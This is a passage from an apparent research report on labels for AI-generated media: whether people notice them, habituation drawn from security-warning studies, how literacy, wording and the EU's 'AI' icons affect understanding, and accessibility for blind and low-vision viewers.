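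Among the 30 people with usable eye-tracking data, those who saw a one-line disclosure spent 19% more time looking at the page than those who saw a detailed one, and moved their eyes between points 18% more often. Prajod and colleagues think that a short notice makes readers wonder what the AI did, so they search the article for signs of it. One of the short notices referred to "an extra layer to the editing process", which would make most people wonder what that layer was. But different people read the short and detailed versions, and in groups this small a few slow readers could account for some of the difference. The measurements also cover the whole page, so they don't show how long anyone looked at the disclosure.

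In interviews, 22 of the 34 remaining participants preferred the detailed version. Six expected people to skip it, as they do cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short notice that readers could expand. That might be the best compromise for readers who want to know more, but they would still have to notice the short notice first.

### Why a real feed is harder

In a lab study, 6 of 40 people missed a disclosure at the top of a short article that researchers had told them to read. People scrolling through TikTok may miss labels more often, since nobody has told them to pay attention and they may leave a clip after two seconds.

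Survey experiments remove most of what makes a label hard to notice. They show one item at a time, usually with the label in the same place, and participants can't scroll past because they are paid to answer questions about it. Asking whether AI made an image also prompts people to look for signs that it did, including a label they might otherwise have missed. Researchers may then exclude anyone who still didn't notice the label. Excluding them is reasonable when studying how people interpret a label, but it makes labels look more effective than they would be among all viewers. If only a third of people scrolling through a feed notice a label and the rest aren't affected by it, the average effect across all of them will be about a third of what an experiment finds among people who all noticed it.

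A fairer test would have people scroll through an ordinary-looking feed without telling them the study is about AI, track how often they look at the label itself, and then give them a surprise question about which posts had one. This would also show whether a label meets the EU code's standard of being noticed under normal conditions. None of the three studies did this, so they can't show what share of people notice an AI label while scrolling. That share is probably well below what the surveys suggest, especially for small tags beside a timestamp.

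### The cost of a conspicuous label

Bigger labels also have drawbacks. In the study of faces, people took more, shorter glances in roughly the same viewing time, so a label may draw some attention from the picture rather than make people look longer. A regulator may want this for a fake picture of a hurricane, but it is a loss for an animated film, which people watch for its pictures. Many participants in the study by Gamage and colleagues asked for smaller labels or for labels that didn't cover the image.

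Noticeable labels can also annoy people. Wogalter and colleagues warn that sound alerts can be irritating because they grab attention, particularly when false alarms are common. An AI label on a holiday photo with one stranger removed isn't false, but it will feel like a false alarm to most people who see it. A prominent label could also hurt the photographer, whose followers may assume that the whole scene is fake. Labeling mistakes also become more harmful as labels become more noticeable, because labels on real photographs led some of Gamage's participants to doubt those too.

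The EU code partly allows for this by letting signatories disclose AI use in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional deepfakes in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A platform could apply the same idea more widely by keeping small labels on most synthetic media and using large or interrupting ones for realistic footage of disasters, elections or medical emergencies. Interruptions would then be rare enough for people to tolerate. But somebody would have to decide which clips qualify, quickly and at enormous scale. A full-screen notice on only the worrying clips would also suggest to viewers that those clips are misleading, so the platform would in effect be issuing a harm label, even if the words were still "Made with AI".

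## Do people stop noticing labels they see often?

People who notice a "Made with AI" label the first few times may stop noticing it after they have seen it many times. Psychologists call this habituation, which means that a response to a stimulus weakens because the stimulus is repeated. Irfan predicts that people will habituate to AI labels and scroll past them, even during an election or breaking news.

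Two features besides the declining response help researchers recognise habituation. The response recovers, at least partly, after a break from the stimulus, and the decline spreads to things that look similar, which researchers call generalisation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain these effects with a theory in which the brain forms a mental model of a stimulus and unconsciously compares later ones with it. If they match, the person pays less attention. After a day without the stimulus, the model has faded a little, so the next one seems newer.

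People can also ignore a label on purpose. A viewer who has looked into 20 labelled clips and found them all harmless may reasonably decide not to check the next one, even though she still sees its label. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) similarly distinguish between people who click past a browser warning because they haven't read or understood it and people who have decided it is a false alarm.

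Some viewers scroll past AI labels because they have stopped noticing them, and others because they have decided the labels are useless. A new colour might make the habituated viewers notice the labels again, but it gives the others no reason to care. Those viewers would need evidence that the labels had become more informative.

### Security warnings over days and weeks

People's attention to a warning can fall very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used fMRI to measure people's brain activity as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

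Vance and colleagues tested whether attention recovers between days by scanning 15 people and tracking their eyes on five consecutive weekdays. Each day the participants looked at 260 images for three seconds each, including 40 different security warnings that appeared four times apiece. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed between showings, for example by gaining a warning symbol or a red background, jiggling, or growing larger.

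People's eyes paused on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Attention to the polymorphic warnings declined more slowly but recovered no more overnight than attention to the others.

People may have paused less because they recognised a familiar warning faster, not because they missed anything. So the same researchers also measured behaviour in a three-week field experiment. They asked students to install and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday, from an app store that seemed to have no connection with the university. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions forbade installing any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or recording from the microphone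 at any time. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the instructions warned that they could lose course credit for breaking them too often.

The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about a third of these listed a risky permission. At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%.

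Habituation is the most likely explanation for most of the gap of 21 percentage points between the two groups. Some students may have ignored the warnings deliberately, having reasonably concluded that they didn't matter because nothing bad happened after installing a risky app. But both groups had that experience, so it can't easily explain the gap. The red backgrounds and animations might also have made the polymorphic warnings more frightening, but then that group should have done better from the start, and it didn't. The 11-point fall among students with polymorphic warnings is harder to explain, and could reflect habituation, a reasoned decision or boredom with the task.

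### Labels that look like other notices

Habituation to ordinary notifications can also carry over to a warning people have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Some participants saw a security warning after the first picture. Others had to dismiss 14 routine notifications about their score, one after each picture, before they saw the warning.

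One of the warnings asked for permission to use the person's location and looked very much like the score notification. The share of people who clicked through it rose from roughly 25% at the start to 46% after the routine notifications, which made the odds of clicking through 2.6 times as high. Click-throughs rose less for a second similar-looking warning, and the evidence for that increase was weaker. They did not rise significantly for two messages that looked quite different.

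The researchers also checked that people weren't just tired. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they dismissed it at about the same speed whether it came first or fifteenth. But participants may simply have learned where to click, which wouldn't happen with an AI label that has no button.

The result is still worrying for AI labels, because most of them look like the other small grey text in an app, such as a location, a "Sponsored" tag or the name of a song. People have spent years learning to skip such lines, so some may already be habituated to an AI label the first time they see one.

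Habituation also creates a difficulty for regulators, who usually want labels to be consistent. Irfan asks for standard patterns across platforms, so that people don't have to relearn what a label means, and the EU offers a common icon. Both make labels easier to recognise, but they also mean people see the same design more often. Platforms could vary the label, as Vance and colleagues varied their warnings, but if it changed too much, viewers might not recognise it or be able to tell a real label from a forged one. A fixed phrase with an occasional change of colour or movement is probably the most variation that is practical, but no one has shown that so small a change would be enough to keep people noticing the label.

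### Designs that resist habituation

People may not keep noticing a warning for longer just because its design is more conspicuous. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues first tested several designs for a software installation warning on people who saw it only once. One design put the important text in yellow on black, following American standards for physical warnings, and worked surprisingly well.

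They then tested the effect of heavy repetition by asking 872 people to spend five minutes dismissing the same dialog box as many times as they could. For the first half of the session, a line of text in the box only showed how many boxes the person had dismissed. Then, without notice, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. With the plain design, only 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and 61% never did. With the yellow-on-black version, about the same share (15%) followed it the first time.

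Designs that delayed people did much better. One made people wait while a yellow highlight moved to the text, another made them drag the mouse across it, and a third made them retype it. Between 44% and 74% of people followed the new instruction at once, and retyping worked best. Some of the difference may come from annoyance, since people stuck with a slow dialog had more reason to look for a way out.

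Everyone in that experiment had seen many repetitions, so it couldn't show how much repetition had reduced attention. The follow-up, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues' *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), added groups who saw few repetitions. With the plain design, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Repetition also made some designs that delayed people less effective, but not the two that forced people to interact with the changing text.

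This is encouraging for rare, important decisions but hard to apply to a video feed. Even after practice, dragging the mouse across the text added three or four seconds per dialog, and hardly anyone would retype "Made with AI" before watching a video for fun. The passive labels that platforms use have none of the features that resisted habituation.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

Akhawe and Felt found that browser warnings are useful, which suggests that people don't stop noticing every warning they see repeatedly. In May and June 2013, they used data from Chrome and Firefox to see how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site anyway.

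| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may steal personal details) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. Click-through rates had been much higher in earlier laboratory studies, at 55% to 80% for older Firefox SSL warnings similar to the one in the table. Some participants later said they had felt safe in the laboratory or had wanted to finish the task, so experiments can make people look more careless than they are.

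These warnings had several advantages over AI labels. They filled the whole page, so nobody could overlook them, and anyone who ignored one put their own computer or bank account at risk. The malware and phishing warnings were also almost always right, and they were rare. Akhawe and Felt's totals work out at an average of about two phishing warnings in five weeks for each copy of Chrome that showed any, while a heavy TikTok user might see that many AI labels in a minute.

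People ignored the SSL warnings more often. These warnings were also less reliable, because a careless website owner can trigger one without any attack. Chrome's warning reappeared every time someone visited the same site, whereas Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted the risk. This may be one reason Chrome users ignored the warnings at more than twice the rate of Firefox users. Chrome also blocked some important sites completely, so people had no chance to heed a warning there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

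Chrome users clicked through warnings for the most common type of SSL error most often and fastest. These made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users clicked through 82% of them. Warnings for expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. It could equally be a reasoned response, since the most common error tends to appear on every visit to a site, and people may have learned that the site is fine. The researchers did not follow individuals over time, so we can't tell how far either explanation holds.

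Extra effort alone didn't seem to stop people from dismissing warnings either. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet more people dismissed Chrome's. This fits the results of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues fairly well, because the designs that kept working in their experiments made people engage with the text, which an extra click doesn't require.

### Forty labels a day

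The accuracy and rarity of labels both depend on what a platform decides to label. In an invented example, someone sees 40 synthetic items a day. One is misleading, and the other 39 are cartoons, filters, adverts and jokes. The platform could label all 40, or only the five that seem most suspect. Suppose for now that the misleading item is among those five.

| | Label everything | Label suspect items |
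|---|---|---|
| Labels a day | 40 | 5 |
| Labels on misleading items | 1 | 1 |
| Labels that call for no action | 39 (97.5%) | 4 (80%) |
| Time to check every labelled item, at one minute each | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Labels a year | 14,600 | 1,825 |

If the platform labels everything, both reasons for ignoring labels are strong. The viewer sees the same notice 14,600 times a year, and she would have to spend 40 minutes a day checking clips to catch one falsehood. Changing the label's appearance might slow habituation, but it wouldn't make the checking more worthwhile. Labelling fewer items helps with both problems.

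But a rule that labels only suspect items will sometimes miss the misleading one. Let *r* be the share of misleading items that the narrow rule catches. Let *b* be the share of labels that people still notice when everything has one, and *n* the share they notice when labels are rarer. More people are warned about misleading items under the narrow rule if

r × n > b, or r > b / n

If habituation is severe, and people notice 10% of labels under the broad rule but 40% under the narrow one, the narrow rule works better as long as it covers more than a quarter of misleading items. If habituation is mild, and the figures are 30% and 40%, it has to cover more than three-quarters. The case for labelling less therefore depends heavily on how quickly people get used to AI labels.

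The narrow rule also leaves 35 synthetic items a day unlabeled. This doesn't matter much if the aim is to prevent false beliefs, but it defeats the aim of telling people where content comes from. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content under EU law, cites research in which users said they would prefer labels on all AI-generated content on social media.

A bigger problem is that a harmless clip can become misleading later. An artist might post a fantasy of Kingston under water, which the narrow rule would reasonably leave unlabelled. A week later someone else might post the same clip as news, and the platform would have to recognise that the new caption makes it deceptive. People who want to deceive would also learn what the platform treats as suspect and make their clips look innocent. If the platform labelled everything, nobody would have to make these judgements.

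The mix of small and conspicuous labels suggested earlier would combine the two rules. Designers of warnings call this hazard matching, which means making a warning look as serious as the danger. Amer and Maris (2006), in *Signal Words and Signal Icons*, found that people became strongly habituated to computer error messages, and that a more alarming word and icon partly reversed the effect. But the conspicuous label would have to look very different from the small one, or people used to skipping the small label could skip both.

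### Tornado warnings

Weather forecasters also have to decide how readily to issue warnings, with much higher stakes. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, a master's thesis (Fields, 2025), reports that about 70% of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms. Meteorologists disagree about whether this is too many. People may tire of frequent warnings, but if forecasters issue fewer, they may miss deadly tornadoes.

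Fields showed 347 people three simulated tornado warnings each, and they reported little fatigue. Those who reported more fatigue trusted forecasters more. Fields concludes that the data don't support fears of over-warning, but three warnings in a survey are far too few to test the effect of years of false alarms in Oklahoma.

Even if people tolerate false tornado alarms, they may not tolerate false alarms about synthetic media. Roughly three tornado warnings in ten are correct, compared with one label in 40 in the example above. Ignoring a tornado warning can also be fatal, whereas ignoring an AI label usually does the viewer little harm.

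### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta has already had to retreat from a label it applied too broadly. In spring 2024 it began labeling images on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI" if the uploader disclosed AI use or Meta's software found signs of AI in the file. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on their real photographs. Some had only used an AI editing tool to remove a small blemish or a distracting object, and the tool had recorded this in the metadata.

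In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" and acknowledged that the old label hadn't always matched what people expected. The new wording was more accurate, since a retouched photograph does involve AI, but less informative. The same pictures still had a label, so the change didn't reduce how often people saw one. In September 2024 Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that had only been edited with AI, but kept it visible on wholly generated content.

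The September change is a version of the narrow rule and has the same weakness. It removes many useless notices from lightly retouched portraits, but it would also move the label into the menu when someone uses an editing tool to add bodies to a real photograph of a flood. People rarely look for such details. In Akhawe and Felt's data, people clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, even though the warning filled their whole screen. It would be better to draw the line by how much an edit changes what the picture appears to show, but metadata about the editing tool often isn't enough to determine that.

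### What is missing for AI labels

No published study seems to have followed the same people through weeks of AI labels to see whether they stop noticing the labels. The claim that people will stop noticing is based on an analogy with security warnings. Most experiments on AI labels test a single exposure or a single session. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), for example, participants saw labelled content about universal basic income once. Its authors caution that repeated labelling may work differently, and they expect the effects to change as people become more familiar with generative AI.

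People might get used to AI labels even faster than to security warnings, because the labels are more frequent, don't interrupt, and rarely matter to the viewer. But people read a security warning for specific information, such as which permission an app is requesting. An AI label nearly always carries the same message, so viewers only need to notice that it is there. They might do this at a glance or out of the corner of an eye long after they have stopped reading it, as drivers recognise a stop sign without reading the word. If so, eye-tracking could show a steep fall in attention to the labels while people still knew which clips were synthetic.

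The study of AI-generated faces by Mitrevska and colleagues offers an easy first test of whether people stop noticing labels. Each participant saw 160 labelled faces in one session, so researchers could compare how people looked at the first few dozen with how they looked at the last few dozen. But one session can't show whether attention recovers after a break, and half of the labels were false, which may have given participants a reason to stop relying on them.

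A proper test would need to last for weeks, and it couldn't just compare people's reactions on the first and last days. A big news story about deepfakes in between could change how everyone responds. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) has a way round this, which it developed for software that advises people on decisions. It splits the effect at time *t* into two parts:

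τ = δ + Δ

Here τ is the effect on people who have had the software all along, δ is the immediate effect on people who are new to it, and Δ is the part due to habituation.

To test for habituation to AI labels, researchers could show three groups the same ordinary-looking feed for a month. One group would see labels throughout, the second only on the last day, and the third never. On the last day, everyone would see the same fake clip. Suppose 50% of the group without labels believed it, compared with 30% of those seeing labels for the first time and 45% of those who had seen them all month. Labels would then reduce belief by 20 points when they were new but by only 5 after a month, so habituation would have removed 15 points of the benefit.

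Many people have already seen thousands of AI labels, so the second group wouldn't be completely new to them. Researchers could partly solve this by using a label design that no platform has used. They could also ask a surprise question about which clips had a label, which would help separate people who had stopped noticing the labels from those who were ignoring them on purpose.

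## Do people with different levels of literacy understand the label?

Viewers who notice an AI label still have to work out what it means. Suppose the uncle opens the link to the flood video and sees "AI info" above it. He can read both words, but he may think the label is a button that opens a chatbot, or that it means AI wrote the caption. Or he may understand that AI was involved in the video but still assume that somebody filmed a real flood.

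### How researchers test a safety symbol

Designers of safety symbols have a standard test for this kind of misunderstanding. Under the American standard, ANSI Z535.3, a symbol should pass the test before anyone uses it without words. Researchers show the symbol to at least 50 people, indicate where it would appear, and ask them to explain its meaning in their own words. At least 85% of the answers must be correct, and no more than 5% may be critical confusions, which are answers that reverse the intended message or could lead someone into danger.

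A well-known critical confusion involves the symbol of a crossed-out pregnant woman on a drug package. It means that pregnant women must not take the drug, but some people thought it meant that the drug prevents pregnancy.

ISO 9186, the international standard, describes a similar test with open questions. Researchers often combine it with a lower pass mark of 67%, which comes from ISO 3864, a standard for safety signs.

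The open-ended question is important because people can misread a symbol and still find it clear. If researchers only ask people to rate clarity, a high rating from someone who misread the symbol counts in its favour. Multiple-choice questions are better, but they suggest meanings that people might not have thought of themselves.

Anyone applying this test to an AI label would first have to decide which answers are correct. For a wholly synthetic video, "a computer made this" seems right, but "someone used AI on this" seems too vague to count. Reading the label as proof that the video is genuine would be a critical confusion. It could be equally dangerous to read the label on a lightly retouched photo of a real evacuation order as proof that the order is fake.

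A pass mark for the whole sample can also hide poor understanding among the people most likely to have trouble. Suppose that 20% of participants have low literacy, and that 40% of them understand a label, compared with 97% of everyone else. The overall score is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 97%, or 85.6%, so the label passes even though most participants with low literacy misunderstood it. A sample of 50 would include only ten such people, too few to measure their understanding precisely. A test of AI labels should therefore recruit enough people with low literacy to report their score separately.

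### Reading a drug label and following it

The best evidence on literacy and short labels comes from medicine. Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006), in *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels*, interviewed 395 English-speaking patients at clinics in three American states. They showed each patient five pill bottles and asked how to take the medicine. Among patients who read at or below the level of a twelve-year-old, 63% misunderstood at least one label, and even among those with adequate literacy, 38% did.

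One of the labels read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". About 71% of the patients with low literacy could correctly state this instruction, but only 35% counted out four pills when the researchers asked them to show how many they would take in a day. Testing only whether patients could state the instruction would have roughly doubled the share who appeared to understand it.

Patients had to multiply two by two to follow the instruction. An AI label requires no arithmetic, but viewers who read "AI-generated" must still infer for themselves that the flood may never have happened. To measure the same gap between explaining a label and applying it, researchers could first ask viewers what the label means and then ask whether anyone should avoid the flooded road.

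Later experiments tried to improve the drug labels. In *Improving Patient Understanding of Prescription Drug Label Instructions* (2009), Davis and colleagues tested several wordings of the same dose on 359 patients. Patients understood 89% of instructions that named parts of the day, such as the morning, compared with 61% of those that gave a number of times per day and 53% of those that gave an interval in hours. The better wording was sometimes longer, but patients didn't have to work out for themselves when to take each dose.

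Adding icons helped less than simplifying the text. Wolf, Davis and colleagues (2010) tested nine warnings on 500 patients in *Improving Prescription Drug Warnings to Promote Patient Comprehension*. Patients interpreted 80% of the standard warnings correctly, 91% of those with simpler text, and 92% of those with simpler text and new icons. Across the whole sample, the icons made no clear difference once the text was simple. They did help patients with limited literacy, who needed help most, but the average alone would again have hidden this benefit.

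An AI label in the same style might read "A computer made this video. Nobody filmed it." Platforms could put this on a wholly generated clip without checking the news, because it would be true even if a similar flood had happened. But it would be wrong on a retouched photograph, and platforms often can't tell how much of a picture AI has changed. It is also much longer than "AI info", so fewer people might read it in a feed. Nobody seems to have tested it on viewers with low literacy.

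### Reading is only one of the skills

Many people with low literacy can probably read an AI label. The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills found that 26% of adults in the participating rich countries scored at Level 1 or below in literacy. People at Level 1 can understand short texts and find clearly marked information, and "Made with AI" is shorter than almost any text in such a test. Most of these people are more likely to have trouble with what the words imply than with reading them, although some adults below Level 1 would struggle to read them.

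Digital literacy, the ability to use apps and online services, is a separate skill from reading. A retired teacher who reads novels may not know whether a line above a video comes from the platform or from the person who posted it. She may not realise that she can tap "AI info" for an explanation, and she could mistake the label for one of the AI features that apps now offer.

Viewers also need to know what AI can do. Someone who thinks of AI as software that sharpens photographs may read "Made with AI" on the flood video and conclude that the colours are slightly unnatural. The label is accurate and he understands the words, but he doesn't know that software can generate the street, the water and the people wading through it. Explaining this once might help him more than redesigning the label.

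Finally, a label can be in a language the viewer doesn't read. An app can translate its own labels into the language of the viewer's phone, but a notice inside the picture stays in the language its maker used. The burning-car video that Annie Lab traced to Douyin had an author's note for Chinese users. Even if a copy on Instagram had kept the note, most viewers there could not have read it.

Literal translation can also mislead readers. The Chinese word for "artificial", *réngōng*, combines the characters for "human" and "work". It is part of the normal term for artificial intelligence, but on its own it can suggest that people did something by hand. Readers could take a label that used only this word to mean that a person made the content.

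Older people with little schooling may lack several of these four abilities. Researchers still need to measure each ability separately, because simpler words won't help someone who has never seen a synthetic video, and a translation won't help someone who mistakes the label for a button. A study that reports only participants' age or education can't show which problem to fix.

### What different words suggest

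In *What Label Should Be Applied to Content Produced by Generative AI?* (2023), the main international study of label wording, Epstein, Fang and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which kinds of content various labels should apply to. Participants matched "AI generated" and "Generated with an AI tool" with content that AI had made, whether or not it was misleading, and "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. The study is now dated, because its participants had seen far less synthetic media than people have today.

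So people seem to understand "AI generated" as describing how content was made, and "manipulated" as something closer to a warning of harm. No term in the study clearly conveyed both that AI had made the content and that it was misleading. A platform that puts "Manipulated" on an advert with an AI-made background risks accusing the advertiser of deceit, while one that puts "AI generated" on a fake evacuation notice doesn't warn people that the notice is misleading.

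The participants were choosing content to fit a label, which is easier than interpreting a label in a feed. They also compared the terms side by side, which may have helped them notice differences they would otherwise have missed. In Gamage and colleagues' study, each participant saw only one design, and some were unsure that "Deepfake" meant AI.

The label "AI-generated" can also be misunderstood when AI made only part of the content. Miotto and Helberger, two Dutch researchers who commented on the first draft of the EU's code of practice, warned that people may assume AI produced everything. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) reviewed research in *Understanding AI transparency* and concluded that generic labels often mislead people in this way. They argue that such labels fall short of even the basic aim of telling people where content came from.

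### Whether more detail helps

Platforms could add detail to the label about how they or the creator used AI. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, tested three levels of detail on 105 people. Each person saw six AI-generated images of subjects such as mountains, animals, protests and robot troops, and two real photographs. The basic label stated only that the image was AI-generated. A longer one also described the picture and named the AI model, and the longest added that the image might not accurately represent real events.

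On a five-point scale, participants rated the longest label about 0.7 points clearer and 1.1 points more informative than the basic one. They also trusted it more. But the level of detail had no significant effect on how believable or manipulated the images seemed, or on whether people expected to like or share them.

This doesn't show that people understood the longest label better. They rated its clarity, but nobody asked them to explain what it meant. The believability result is also hard to interpret, because someone could call a picture of a protest believable if it looked realistic, even knowing AI had made it. Every AI image had some label, so the experiment couldn't show how labeling an AI image compares with leaving it unlabeled.

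The sample is the biggest problem for questions about literacy, because about 96% of participants were undergraduates and 70% had tried an image generator. Extra text that students find informative could hinder someone who reads slowly. The drug-label experiments suggest that longer wording can help if the added words spell out what to do, but a viewer who has never heard of an AI model can't learn what to do from its name.

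In written answers, 40% of Chen and colleagues' participants wanted technical details, such as the tool or model. Another 24% wanted to know whether AI had made all or only part of the image, and 15% wanted to know its purpose, such as satire or education. Knowing whether AI made all or part of the image seems the most useful of these for ordinary viewers, since it affects whether there was ever a real scene. The EU's icons are meant to show this distinction.

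### The three EU icons

All three icons are built around the capital letters "AI", and creators and publishers can use them free of charge. The European Commission gives each a different purpose:

| Icon | When to use it | One of the Commission's examples |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" alone | AI had some part in the content, or the user adds their own text or an interactive layer | A deepfake video with the words "voices generated with" before the icon |
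| "AI" with "GENERATED" | AI made everything, and humans contributed only the prompt | An entirely synthetic video of a politician |
| "AI" with "MODIFIED" | AI changed existing human-made content enough to turn it into a deepfake | A real photograph with a politician's face swapped in |

The icon for modified content is a sensible addition, and its wording is better than the law's phrase, "generated or manipulated", because "manipulated" suggests deceit to many people. But "MODIFIED" covers very different changes. It doesn't tell viewers whether AI added a politician or, as in another of the Commission's examples, put furniture in an authentic photograph of an empty flat.

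Some synthetic media doesn't fit either of the icons with words. The fake Marcos video combined generated pictures with genuine news audio, so it was neither wholly generated nor an altered version of a real recording. Labelling it "MODIFIED" would suggest that a real video of the collapse existed. The best choice would probably be the basic icon with custom text, such as "pictures generated with AI", but that depends on the uploader taking some care.

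The icons changed over a short period. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) published a second draft of the code. Its drafters called the icon designs "rough first iterations" and planned to discuss them further and "preferably test" them before the final version. Miotto and Helberger had already recommended testing the icons and the accompanying messages before anyone used them.

The tests compared icon designs in several EU countries. They measured how authentic the content seemed, whether people noticed, recognised and understood the icons, and how much they trusted them. All the designs did well on noticeability. Adding text helped on every measure, and according to the final code, designs with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants also said that explicit text made the icon less ambiguous.

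That fits the drug-label research, where clear words accounted for most of the improvement in understanding. But the Commission's summary doesn't mention critical confusions, or give the number of participants or the share who understood each icon. An increase in correct answers from 40% to 60% could be statistically significant and still leave the icon well below the ANSI pass mark.

It also doesn't say whether people with low literacy took part. If they did, the results should show them separately. If they didn't, the finding about added text may not apply to them. People who read with difficulty gain less from the word "MODIFIED" than fluent readers do, and "changed" would be easier. The code promised that the study's findings and methods would be public, and regulators should see both before they treat the icons as proven.

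The label's language is another weakness. The code requires the English letters "AI" unless a country's language laws rule them out, although the usual abbreviation is "KI" in German and "IA" in French and Spanish. Many Europeans now recognise the English letters, and a common symbol saves people from learning a new one in each country. But those who don't recognise the letters are likely to be the people who know least about what AI can do.

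For audio, the code lets companies give the spoken disclaimer in the language of the recording or in English. A fake phone call in Greek could therefore begin with an English sentence that many listeners wouldn't understand. Companies may also use an earcon, a short sound that stands for a message, if they teach the public what it means. A tone has no obvious connection with AI, so people who hadn't learned its meaning would be unlikely to guess it.

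### What a viewer should conclude

An accurate AI label supports a fairly limited conclusion, which is that AI made or changed some of what the viewer sees or hears. The EU code states explicitly that disclosure is not meant to tell people how trustworthy the content is. A charity may use an AI-made illustration for a true report about hunger, while a genuine photograph with a false date can mislead everyone who sees it. People can easily draw stronger conclusions from the labels than this:

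| What the viewer sees | What it supports | Possible misreading | Evidence for the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | AI made the content, or at least part of it | AI made everything | The research review by Helberger and colleagues |
| "AI" or "AI info" | AI had some part in the content | The words open an AI feature, or AI wrote the caption | Plausible, but apparently untested |
| A sparkle | Very little without accompanying text | The app is offering an AI tool | Designers' experience |
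| A Content Credentials symbol | The file has a record of its origin and edits | The content is genuine, or a gap in the record means it is fake | An experiment for the second misreading |

The sparkle is a particularly poor label because it already has another meaning in apps, where Friedman explains that it often marks a feature that uses AI. Someone who has tapped a sparkle to summarise an email could reasonably expect the one beside a video to summarise the video. Friedman advises pairing any icon with plain text such as "AI-generated", and the EU's tests also support this.

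The credentials symbol is even harder to understand, because cameras can attach Content Credentials to real photographs and generators can attach them to synthetic ones. The viewer has to open the record and interpret it. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues showed such records to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The records often made people doubt deceptive content, but people sometimes disbelieved honest content too when its record was incomplete or invalid. Platforms routinely damage these records, so a faulty one is weak evidence that a picture is deceptive.

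People can also take an AI label on a picture to mean that the accompanying claim is false. In research described in 2026 by CISPA, a German centre for information security, participants doubted true content more often when it had an AI label. Some of this doubt may be reasonable, since an AI-made picture is no evidence for the claim, and a person who had relied on it should become less sure. But a person who concludes that the claim is false has misread the label. Other short notices, including WhatsApp's forwarding tags, have similar problems.

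Researchers could separate these misreadings by asking people whether AI made the whole picture, whether the event happened, and whether the caption is true. For many labelled posts, the correct answer to the last two questions is "I can't tell from the label". A test that always counted "false" as correct would give people points for misunderstanding the label.

### Screen readers and low vision

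Blind people often use screen readers, software that reads aloud the text and buttons on a screen. A screen reader can read a platform's label if the developers have coded it as text or given the icon a text description. Otherwise, it may skip the label or announce only "image". The Commission encourages descriptions stating that AI generated or altered the content, and recommends that assistive software be able to navigate any second layer of information.

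A label inside the picture survives forwarding but helps only sighted recipients. A screen reader normally can't read letters that are part of the image, and a description attached to the original post is lost when the file is forwarded. A blind member of the family group could hear the flood video's realistic rain and shouting without knowing that a notice is on the screen. A spoken disclaimer in the video would reach her and survive forwarding, but the code requires one only when a visual label is impossible.

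Some phones can recognise text in pictures, which may help with a still image. In a video, the software would have to detect the label while it was visible and distinguish it from captions and signs in the scene.

People with low vision may see the label but be unable to read it. The code encourages companies to follow the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which require a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and 3 to 1 for large text and important graphics. White letters on a medium-grey background have a ratio of about 4 to 1. If the letters are half transparent, as in one version of the EU's icons, the ratio falls to about 2.2 to 1, which is below both minimums. A solid box behind the letters would fix this, even over moving footage.

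Enlarging the text on a phone doesn't necessarily enlarge a label that is part of the video. Zooming in on the picture can push a label in the top-right corner off the screen, so someone who needs magnification could watch the whole clip without seeing the label.

Deaf people cannot hear a spoken label on synthetic audio. The code requires a visible label alongside the spoken one when a screen is available, and its accessibility measures include a vibration before a synthetic recording plays. As with the earcon, people would first have to learn what the vibration means, since phones already vibrate for many other reasons.

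The code lists many of these measures, but the published summaries of the icon tests don't report results for blind people or people with low vision. Miotto and Helberger cite earlier research on misinformation warnings among these users. Its title begins with one participant's explanation, "I Just Didn't Notice It". A fair test would let people use their own screen readers and magnification settings, and then ask them the same open question as everyone else, "What does this label mean?"

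## Do people believe the body that issues the label?

A viewer can understand a label and still reject it. Someone who sees "AI-generated" under a video of a flood may think the platform has made a mistake, or that somebody wants to play down the flood. As Mitrevska and colleagues point out, a label gives viewers a category and no evidence for it. Viewers therefore can't easily check the label and have to trust whoever issued it.

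### Expertise and trustworthiness

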